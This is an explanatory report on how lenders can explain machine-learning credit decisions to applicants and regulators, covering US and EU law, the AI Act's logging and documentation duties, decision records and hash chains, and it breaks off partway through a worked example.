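# Explaining model predictions to regulators: audit records, tracing outputs to their data, and corrective action

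## Automated decisions and the people who must account for them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, wholly or in large part, from data about that person. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, public agencies to check benefit claims, and employers to sort job applications. Many of these systems contain a machine-learning model, a formula whose numbers a firm has fitted to records of past cases rather than set by hand. The resulting decisions are hard to account for because nobody at the firm wrote down a reason for refusing a particular applicant. The applicant may still ask for a reason, as may a regulator, a public authority with legal power to inspect a firm's automated decisions and order changes.

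The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 75% of firms were already using AI. The Stack, a technology news site, reported from the same survey that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. The model is therefore usually one part of a decision, and an account of the decision has to cover the other parts too.

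### How past cases become a score

The usual method is supervised learning. A lender collects records of earlier borrowers. Each record holds features, which are the input values the model will use (a debt ratio, say, or a count of missed payments), and a label, which states how the loan turned out. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, set out the training step in general form. Write x for a borrower's features, y for the label and h for a candidate prediction rule. A loss function l(h(x), y) measures how far the rule's prediction lies from the label. Training searches a chosen family of rules for the one with the lowest average loss over all n past records:

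minimise (1/n) × [ l(h(x₁), y₁) + l(h(x₂), y₂) + … + l(h(xₙ), yₙ) ]

To train many kinds of model, the computer starts with a poor formula, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the formula's numbers until the errors stop shrinking. The lender then applies the finished formula to people whose outcome nobody knows yet.

This procedure doesn't check whether a label is right. If the records wrongly list a hundred borrowers as defaulters, training will fit the formula to those errors too. The label also depends on a definition. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, describes application scoring as a way of applying the bank's own definition of good and bad accounts. According to *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023), one common test is whether the borrower fell 90 days or more behind within two years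 of opening a new line of credit. Someone who fell that far behind during a long illness and later repaid in full would still count as bad.

A model trained on good labels still makes mistakes. Davis and colleagues trained several models on a public dataset of home-equity credit lines. Their best, a neural network (a layered formula with many adjustable numbers), predicted the label correctly in 74.75% of cases, and rules simple enough to read reached 70–72%. These were proofs of concept, and a commercial lender may do better. But at these rates, about one prediction in four is wrong even when the system is working properly, so a single bad refusal does not prove a fault.

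The choice of what to minimise also affects how accurate a model is for each group. Kirat and colleagues reproduce a synthetic example in which minimising the average loss gives 97% accuracy on a majority group and 58% on a minority. Minimising the loss of the worst-served group instead gives 83% and 82%. A member of the minority who received a wrong prediction from the model trained on average loss would not find the reason in their own data.

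### From score to decision

The model's output is a number, often an estimated probability of default, which the lender may convert into a score where higher means safer. According to FinRegLab, a US research organisation, lenders then assign applicants to risk tiers and decide which tiers they are willing to approve. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), which the US deposit insurer wrote for its bank examiners, says that banks weigh scores differently, choose where in the process to use them and set cut-offs to suit their appetite for risk. The threshold is therefore a business decision, and an applicant refused by one bank might get the loan from another with the same score.

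Models often operate alongside other rules. Banks interviewed for *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) reported using AI with older systems of fixed "business rules". At one bank, a model with around ten variables gave mortgage applications traffic-light colours to support the office staff who assessed them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, also separates the score from the decision. In an example from its *What is ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, an insurer derives a risk score from drivers' social media posts and bases the premium on it. The ICO treats producing the score as profiling, and basing the premium on it with no meaningful human involvement as the automated decision.

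Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement in a decision is meaningful only if the reviewer examines the case before the decision takes effect, considers the relevant data, has the training to understand the system's limits, and has the authority to change the result. Spot checks do not qualify because they leave some decisions unreviewed. The ICO's impact assessment for the guidance (2026) cites evidence that firms implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, summarises similar ICO findings on recruitment, where many employers described their tools as decision support although often no person had any meaningful part in the outcome. A firm that tells a regulator "a member of staff made the final decision" therefore needs evidence to support that claim.

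### One refused loan

Suppose a lender approves scores of 600 or more. A reference applicant, with neither a high debt ratio nor any missed payments on record, scores 660. The model's scores for the four possible combinations are these:

| High debt ratio | Recorded missed payments | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 660 | Approval |
| Yes | No | 630 | Approval |
| No | Yes | 620 | Approval |
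| Yes | Yes | 560 | Refusal |

An applicant with both on file scores 560, and the lender refuses the loan. Its staff had expected approval.

Even with figures this simple, the cause of the refusal is hard to state. The debt ratio alone takes 30 points off the reference score, and the missed payments alone take off 40. Subtracting both would give a score of 590, but the model's score is 560. The other 30 points are lost only when both entries are present, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. Removing either entry would bring the applicant's score back above 600. Shapley values, which divide a score among its inputs, and counterfactuals, which describe a change that would reverse the result, handle this differently.

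The lender suspects two causes. The missed payments in the file may belong to someone else, perhaps a person with a similar name. If so, the model processed false input correctly, and the applicant should have scored 630 and received the loan. Alternatively, the payments may be the applicant's own, and the training records may label past borrowers with this combination as "defaulted" although they repaid. In that case the formula is wrong, and every applicant with a similar file may have scored too low. Nobody can say what the proper score would be without correcting the labels and retraining the model. Both faults could also be present, and the score of 560 does not help to tell them apart.

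The file mix-up could be as large a problem as the bad labels. If a faulty name-matching program put the payments on this file, it has probably made the same error with other people's files. The ICO, using out-of-date data as its example, notes that errors in automated processes can scale quickly and affect large numbers of people.

### Who is asking, and what they want to know

The applicant wants to know why they were turned down and whether they can contest the decision. The most useful thing the lender can give them may be a list of the data it used. The applicant can see at once that the missed payments on it are not theirs, which nobody could work out from the model. A common alternative is advice on how to qualify next time, which Davis and colleagues successfully generated for 99% of the people in their test data. But advice to build a cleaner payment record doesn't help someone who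 never missed a payment.

The developer, who builds or maintains the model, wants to know what went wrong. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey for industry practitioners, lists debugging and better performance as the benefits of explanations for data scientists. In the loan case, a developer has to check the incoming data, the training records, the code that joins them and the threshold. The developer often works for the provider, the firm that builds the system, and not for the deployer, the firm that uses it to make decisions. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on financial regulation, cites the Bank of England survey, in which half of respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models. A lender in that position may be unable to investigate why it refused a loan.

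An auditor is anyone who checks a system against a standard, whether a regulator's staff, an outside firm or an internal team. If the lender states that the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal, the applicant may accept that as an answer, but the auditor must test whether it is true. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that misleading explanations can appear plausible, so an explanation that sounds sensible needs just as much testing.

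A regulator investigating a complaint about a refused loan asks whether the lender followed the law and who else the fault has affected. Correcting the applicant's file settles the complaint but leaves the second question open. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. Individual customers mostly need local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with global ones. This division is useful but too simple for the refused loan, because the regulator needs to know both which inputs led to this refusal and how the model treats everyone with a similar file. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences.

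### Explanation, interpretability, transparency and traceability

Official bodies define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently, and in one case the definitions are nearly reversed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings arrived there. In *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, explainability concerns how, and interpretability concerns why, including what the output means to the user. A buyer who is promised an "interpretable" system could therefore expect either a formula that people can follow or a statement of reasons, depending on which document the buyer has read.

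From here on, this report follows the usage of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, which is close to that of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees data protection in EU institutions. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. It is post hoc if a separate method produces it after the model has made its prediction. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow the model's own calculation. The EDPS (2025) illustrates interpretability with a formula for house prices: 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a postcode score. Anyone can work out that a 100-square-metre home with three rooms and a postcode score of 2 comes to 195,000, and can see how much each part added.

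Transparency means that a firm discloses information about its system and its decisions to applicants, regulators and the public. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, this does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct, from records, which data, model version, settings and human decisions produced an outcome, a definition close to the one in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends it to how a system came to be built and for what purpose. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* states that traceability should enable firms to analyse outputs and respond to inquiries.

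A firm can have some of these properties without the others. The lender could send the applicant a clear and honest letter but keep no record of which model version it ran, or it could keep complete logs and disclose none of them. If it replaced its model with one as easy to follow as the house-price formula, the applicant could check the arithmetic line by line, but the lender would still need traceability to show whose missed payments it used to build the model.

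### Explaining a process and explaining an outcome

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes between process-based and outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that a firm followed good practice in designing and running its system. An outcome-based explanation covers what happened in one particular decision. The ICO applies this distinction to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

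The data type fits the refused loan closely. Its outcome-based part covers the inputs to the specific decision and their sources, where a stranger's missed payments would show up. Its process-based part covers how the firm collected its training data, how it assessed the quality of that data and what it did about any problems. An investigation of the labels would begin there, but somebody would still have to examine the records themselves, because having a procedure for checking labels does not establish that the procedure caught the bad ones. A lender that answers the applicant's "why me?" with an assurance that it validates its models every year has described its process, but it has neither explained the decision nor removed the missed payments from the file.

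## What the law lets a regulator ask for

The laws that apply to automated decisions require four things from firms: reasons for the person affected, documents about the system, logs that the system records while it runs, and access for an authority that wants to examine the system. A firm can meet some of these requirements but not others, so the lender in the example might send the applicant a lawful letter and still have no logs to show the regulator.

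In the EU, two laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over data about them. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates products, and places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as one example of a high-risk use. Most of the duties for high-risk systems have not started yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For credit scoring, they start on 2 December 2027. In the United States, the duties come mainly from credit law and bank supervision.

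### Reasons for a refused borrower in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and a federal rule called Regulation B implements it. A lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant a statement of reasons or tell them that they have a right to one. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. An explanation such as "You scored 560 and we require 600" is therefore insufficient, even if it is accurate.

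Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must draw its reasons from the factors it actually scored. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. To choose the reasons, it may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls.

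These methods suit a scorecard in which every factor has its own points. In the refused loan, 30 of the 100 lost points come from the combination of a high debt ratio and missed payments, so the lender would have to divide those points between the two factors before ranking them. The letter would list both factors however the points were divided, but with two hundred factors, the method of division could determine which four it lists.

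In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that they had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they used, and that a model's opacity was no defence. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but this did not change Regulation B. The regulation has no exemption for lenders that cannot work out why their model refused someone.

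A CFPB rule of 2026 removed disparate impact from Regulation B. Under this doctrine, a lender could break the law with a policy that was neutral on its face but excluded a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, at a higher rate. The lender's defence was a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. A regulator therefore had good reason to ask for approval rates by group and for the alternative models the lender had tested. Those figures no longer prove a violation of Regulation B by themselves, but they may still help to show that a lender treated people differently because of their group. The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state lending laws, and applicants still have a right to a statement of reasons.

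### The €10 phone contract

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Legal scholars disagreed for years about whether this phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of one decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

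The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it owed her nothing beyond the score she already had and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

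The scoring company had to answer for the phone operator's refusal because of an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In that case, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another firm relies heavily on it. If a lender buys its scores, the supplier may therefore also owe the applicant an explanation.

In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither explaining the logic nor properly justifying its refusal to do so. CK still got nothing. The company supplied no further information, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had already done enough. CK then took her case to Vienna's Administrative Court. That court had to determine exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over, and it appointed an expert, who listed four items as the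 minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to verify this information, so Dun & Bradstreet would have to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same calculation rule during the six months before and the six months after hers.

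In the refused loan example, other people's scores would help the applicant check the lender's explanation. Suppose the lender said that the debt ratio and the missed payments each lower a score by 50 points. Subtracting both from the reference score of 660 gives 560, the applicant's real score, so the applicant would have no reason to doubt the explanation. But the same rule predicts 610 for anyone with only one of the two entries, and the model gives those people 630 or 620. The explanation is therefore false, and the applicant could not discover this from their own file.

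The Vienna court wanted such a check because the information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, including her score, pointed to a very good credit standing, while the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The court reasoned that if nobody could verify a company's disclosures, any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless. It referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

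In its ruling of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot provide only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. It must still give an explanation if its system is complex. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

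The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list. Under the Court's suggestion, the lender could simply tell the refused applicant that without the missed payments, the score would have been 630 and the lender would have approved the loan. That answer is true even if the payments belong to somebody else. To detect the file mix-up, the applicant can use another part of Article 15(1), the right to see their personal data, which the Court pointed out allows people to check that the data are correct.

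The Court left the Vienna court to establish the facts about CK's two contradictory results. If Dun & Bradstreet had withheld the profile it produced for the phone operator, CK could obtain it through her right of access. The company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result it had sent her.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This procedure would apply to the expert's comparison scores, at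 least where they would identify other customers.

CK may therefore never be able to check the explanation herself. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court that receives the secret material should test the accuracy of the company's account. The Court of Justice answered only that the authority or court must balance the interests involved. However, Article 58 of the GDPR lets a supervisory authority obtain all the information it needs for its tasks. This means a regulator can demand comparison scores, though it may not have the staff to make good use of them.

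### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which overlaps with the first. *Article 86*, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

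The right in Article 86 does not depend on the decision being solely automated. If a loan officer with real authority looks at the score of 560, reads the file and refuses the loan, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, but Article 86 can. Such cases are probably common, since few AI uses in UK finance are fully autonomous. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it may have limited practical effect because of its overlap with the GDPR. How much it adds for borrowers will depend on the SCHUFA ruling, because the more heavily loan officers rely on a score, the more likely it is that the GDPR already covers the case.

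Neither right helps the applicant much with the second suspected fault in the refused loan, that the model's training labels were wrong. An honest explanation would describe how the model treated the file, but it would not show whether the labels were right. Checking them requires documents and data that applicants do not normally receive.

### Documents about the system

Article 11 of the AI Act requires a provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. The contents are in Annex IV. They include:

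- the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it optimises for
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- how accurate the system is, both overall and for the groups it is meant to be used on
- test reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible.

The labelling procedure is the part relevant to the lender's suspicion about repaid loans, since it should at least show whether the provider counted late payers as defaulters even when they eventually repaid.

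Small and medium-sized companies may supply these elements on a simplified form, which the Commission still has to design. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended this option to "small mid-caps". *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, describes these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover of up to €150 million. Many specialist suppliers of scoring software would qualify. The simplified form has to cover the same elements as the full version, but how much detail it will give auditors is unclear until the Commission publishes it.

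Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. These cover accuracy, known risks, ways to collect and read the logs and, "where applicable", any features of the system that help to explain its output. Because of that qualification, Article 13 doesn't oblige a provider to build any particular explanation tool. A lender could therefore owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86 while using a purchased system that offers little help in producing one.

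The same problem can arise when a provider builds its system on another company's model. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and assistance the supplier will give, and since the 2026 amendments a breach can lead to a fine. The requirement exempts most tools and components released under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose AI models, which are built for a wide range of tasks.

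Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the lender refused a loan nine years after that date, the provider would have to keep the documentation for only one more year.

American bank supervisors describe similar documents but demand much less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how US banks manage their models since 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that a bank keep an inventory of its models, validate them (usually before first use), compare their output with real outcomes, and have independent experts challenge them. Where a bank cannot easily examine the theory behind a model,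 it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself. The agencies state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", but they add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds no documents for a scoring model therefore has to connect the gap to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, and can't object simply because SR 26-2 recommends them. SR 26-2 also gives less guidance on documentation than SR 11-7, which expected enough detail for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, its limits and its main assumptions. SR 26-2 notes only that adequate documentation helps.

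SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, so it would apply to the lender's score. It does not cover fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, which probably leaves out the 600-point cut-off. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with some independence. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing quickly, and left banks to decide on suitable controls. If the lender used a language model to summarise the applicant's file for a loan officer, an examiner would have no specific standard in SR 26-2 for that summary.

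The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models. When a bank turns away a good borrower because of someone else's missed payments, the bank loses a little interest, but the borrower may lose a house. Documents written to manage the bank's risk need not record the borrower's loss.

### Logs that the system writes

A technical file describes a system in general, so an investigator needs records from the day of the refusal to find out what happened then. The main provision on such records is the AI Act's *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying when it may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the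 provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. These systems must be able to log:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
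- the identity of the people who verified the result.

Article 12 has no equivalent list for credit scoring. It does not expressly require a log to contain the applicant's debt ratio, the source of the missed payments, the model version, the score, the threshold or the name of the loan officer. A regulator could argue that "traceability", which the Article also mentions, is impossible without most of these, and may well be right. But the three purposes concern the safety and performance of the system as a whole. A provider could reply that error messages and daily approval rates are enough for monitoring, although neither would help anyone reconstruct a single refusal.

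Even fuller logs may not record how people were involved in a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 position paper, notes that current practice concentrates on system events such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. It argues that such logs do not meet Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody really exercised. Courts need not accept this reading of the Act, but the practical point holds for the refused loan. If the lender claims that a member of staff reviewed the case, a log containing only the model's inputs and outputs cannot support the claim.

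The AI Act also requires providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law may change this period, and data protection law discourages firms from keeping personal data longer than they need. Banks and other regulated financial firms must keep the logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, notes that Article 12 expects logging over a system's whole lifetime, while the minimum retention period is only six months.

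The six-month minimum is short for lending, where a lender can wait up to two years to label a loan good or bad. By the time it knows how comparable borrowers turned out, the logs that would have helped to test the refusal may be gone. In the United States, Regulation B requires consumer lenders to keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months. The rule long predates machine learning and does not mention model versions, but it requires records of each decision, which Article 12 does not.

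### Access for an authority

Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, far more access than an applicant has. Where their work requires it, providers must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing datasets, remotely if necessary. For banks and other regulated financial firms, the authority will normally be the existing financial supervisor. That supervisor could search the training records for past borrowers with both a high debt ratio and missed payments, and check whether those marked as defaulters had in fact repaid.

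Source code is harder to get. The authority has to make a reasoned request, access must be necessary to assess whether the system complies, and tests based on the data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. In the case of the refused loan, this restriction would probably do little harm, because the code that trains a credit model may be ordinary and the authority would learn more from the data and from running the trained model on test applications. Article 74 does not list the trained model separately, but the EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets authorities demand technical information about a product, including access to embedded software where they need it.

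Other public bodies have to go through the market surveillance authority. Under Article 77, as the European Parliament and Council amended it in 2026, an equality body investigating lending discrimination can ask that authority for any documentation that exists under the AI Act. The authority must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. The equality body keeps any direct powers it has under other laws.

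The 2026 amendments give the strongest powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. It can order a firm to give access to its systems, explain them, and retain any data the Office considers necessary. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Firms that refuse face periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The order to retain data could be especially useful because a firm might otherwise lawfully delete its logs after six months, during an investigation. But the AI Office has these powers only over certain systems, chiefly those where the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model beneath it, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its powers don't cover systems that financial institutions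 provide for their regulated services, so the case of the refused loan would stay with the national supervisor.

Bank examiners in the United States get their access to records from banking statutes, not from SR 26-2. The new guidance's softer wording therefore doesn't reduce that access, but it does affect what examiners can expect to find in the records.

### When the AI Act's duties start

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of its high-risk rules. The 2026 Regulation changed the date for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27) and kept it for most of the rest.

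| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including Articles 74, 77 and 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 11 to 13, 18, 19 and 26 for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. The Act will apply to their operators only if the design changes significantly after the relevant date in 2027 or 2028. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that the exemption covers a whole type of product, not just units already sold. A lender could buy a scoring system in 2029 and still be exempt if the supplier had first sold that product before December 2027 and had not changed its design.

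It is hard to say what counts as a significant change. Lenders retrain their models regularly, and new data can change many scores without changing the documented design. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment. A system that went on sale before the rules applied may never have had such an assessment.

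The exemption also makes it harder to say when Article 86 starts to apply. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), told consumers that the right to an explanation would apply from 2 August 2026. The Regulation adopted in July 2026 did not amend Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, explains that obligations the Regulation did not specifically address keep their original dates. On that reading, the right already exists. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule classifying Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

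Even if the right exists now, it may bind almost nobody. Every credit-scoring system in use today went into service before 2 December 2027. Read literally, the exemption places the operators of these systems, including lenders, outside the whole Act until a system's design changes significantly after that date. A court might read it more narrowly, because the recital explaining the exemption is mainly about giving providers time to prepare. Until a court decides, the GDPR right that CK won is a safer basis for an EU applicant's request than Article 86 alone.

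The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and the EU then officially recognises, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The Commission first proposed to link the new deadlines to the standards' availability, but according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the final agreement set fixed dates instead. The duties will therefore start whether or not the standards are ready.

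National authorities were also behind schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their central contact points, with three more countries awaiting final national decisions. The Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and consulted on them until 23 July. Without a finished standard for logging, each provider has to decide which events are "relevant" under Article 12, so two lenders that both believe they comply could keep very different records of the same kind of refusal.

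## Decision records: what must be logged to reconstruct a prediction

A decision record is the stored data about one automated decision: the inputs, the model version, the output, the rules the firm applied and the actions of its staff. An auditor who has never worked at the firm should be able to replay the decision without help from its staff, by running the recorded inputs through the recorded model version and checking whether the output matches. The auditor should also be able to learn from the record who did what, and when.

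A decision record needs to let a regulator reproduce the score and see how staff handled the application. A lender that keeps only the inputs and the model can reproduce the score of 560 but cannot tell whether a loan officer ever opened the file. Keeping only the officer's name and the letter is also not enough, because the regulator could not verify the score. Neither Article 12 of the AI Act nor Regulation B specifies a record that does both, so a lender has to work out what to log from the questions an auditor would ask.

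### The record for the refused loan

Suppose the lender counts any debt ratio above 40% as high, and the applicant's ratio is 42%. A full record of the refusal would look like this:

| Field | Entry for the refused loan | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs and their sources | Application form; the credit agency's reply, with the name and date of birth on each missed payment | Whose missed payments these were |
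| Computed features | Debt ratio 42%, "high"; missed payments, "yes" | Whether the lender's code turned the raw data into the right inputs |
| Model and code version | Scoring model 7.2 and data-preparation code 3.1, with a stored copy of each | Whether the same system gives 560 again |
| Score | 560 | Whether a replay matches the original |
| Threshold | 600 | Whether 560 meant refusal on that day |
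| Rules applied | Minimum age and minimum income; the applicant met both | Whether a fixed rule, and not the score, caused the refusal |
| Explanation and its method | Two reasons, with the name, version and settings of the method that produced them | Whether anyone can repeat the method and get the same reasons |
| Human review | Officer 17 opened the file at 10:42 and confirmed the refusal at 10:43 | Who could have changed the result |
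| Times | Agency data arrived at 10:40; the model ran at 10:41 | Whether the review came before the decision took effect |
| Notice | Full text of the letter, which left at 16:00 | What the lender told the applicant |

The record needs to include the raw data as well as the computed features, even though the model uses only the features. A replay of "high debt ratio, missed payments" returns 560 whether the missed payments belong to the applicant or to a stranger. A replay from the raw data also returns 560 if the faulty matching program makes the same match again. The auditor can find the mix-up only by comparing the name and date of birth on the agency's entry with those on the application form. Replay therefore tests whether the record is complete and the system behaved as the lender claims, but not whether the inputs were true.

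The version field must cover the data-preparation code as well as the model. Suppose the lender changes this code six months after the refusal so that only ratios above 45% count as high, but keeps the same scoring model. If the auditor then runs the applicant's raw data through the current code, 42% no longer counts as high, the score comes out at 620, and the lender appears to have wrongly refused the applicant. A version number would show the auditor that the code had changed, but repeating the original calculation requires the old code itself and any software libraries it depends on.

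If a replay with the logged versions gives a score of 590 instead of 560, something is wrong with the record. The lender may have logged the wrong version, or someone may have edited an input or manually adjusted the score without recording it. The mismatch doesn't show which of these happened, but it gives the regulator good reason to stop relying on the lender's account.

The entries on human review are the easiest to complete without recording much of use. Officer 17 had the file open for one minute, and may have checked two entries on a short file or only clicked a button. The record is more informative if it also includes what the screen displayed, the officer's reasons, and whether the officer had the authority to approve the loan. An auditor can then look for patterns across many records. An officer who confirmed all of the last 2,000 refusals, at under a minute each, probably did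 not provide the meaningful involvement that the ICO's draft guidance describes.

Searching across records also helps the regulator learn who else the fault has affected. Once the auditor knows that a version of the matching program attached a stranger's payments to this file, the lender can find every refusal that relied on that version, compare names and dates of birth, and replay each affected case with the false entries removed. Without version numbers and raw inputs, the lender would have to wait for the other victims to complain.

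### Making later changes visible

A firm under investigation has a motive to alter its records in its favor. After the complaint, a manager at the lender might change the time officer 17 confirmed the refusal from 10:43 to 11:13, so that a one-minute review appears to have taken half an hour. In an ordinary database, this edit could leave no trace.

A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. The same file always produces the same string, the change of a single digit produces a completely different one, and for a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching string. In a chain, the software calculates each record's hash from the record's own contents together with the hash of the record before it:

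hash of record 102 = H(contents of record 102, hash of record 101)

hash of record 103 = H(contents of record 103, hash of record 102)

Let record 102 be the refused loan. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters (a real one might have 64).

| Record | Hash before the manager's edit | Hash after it |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| 102, the refused loan | 7c1e | e05a |
| 103 | 94b2 | 2f6d |

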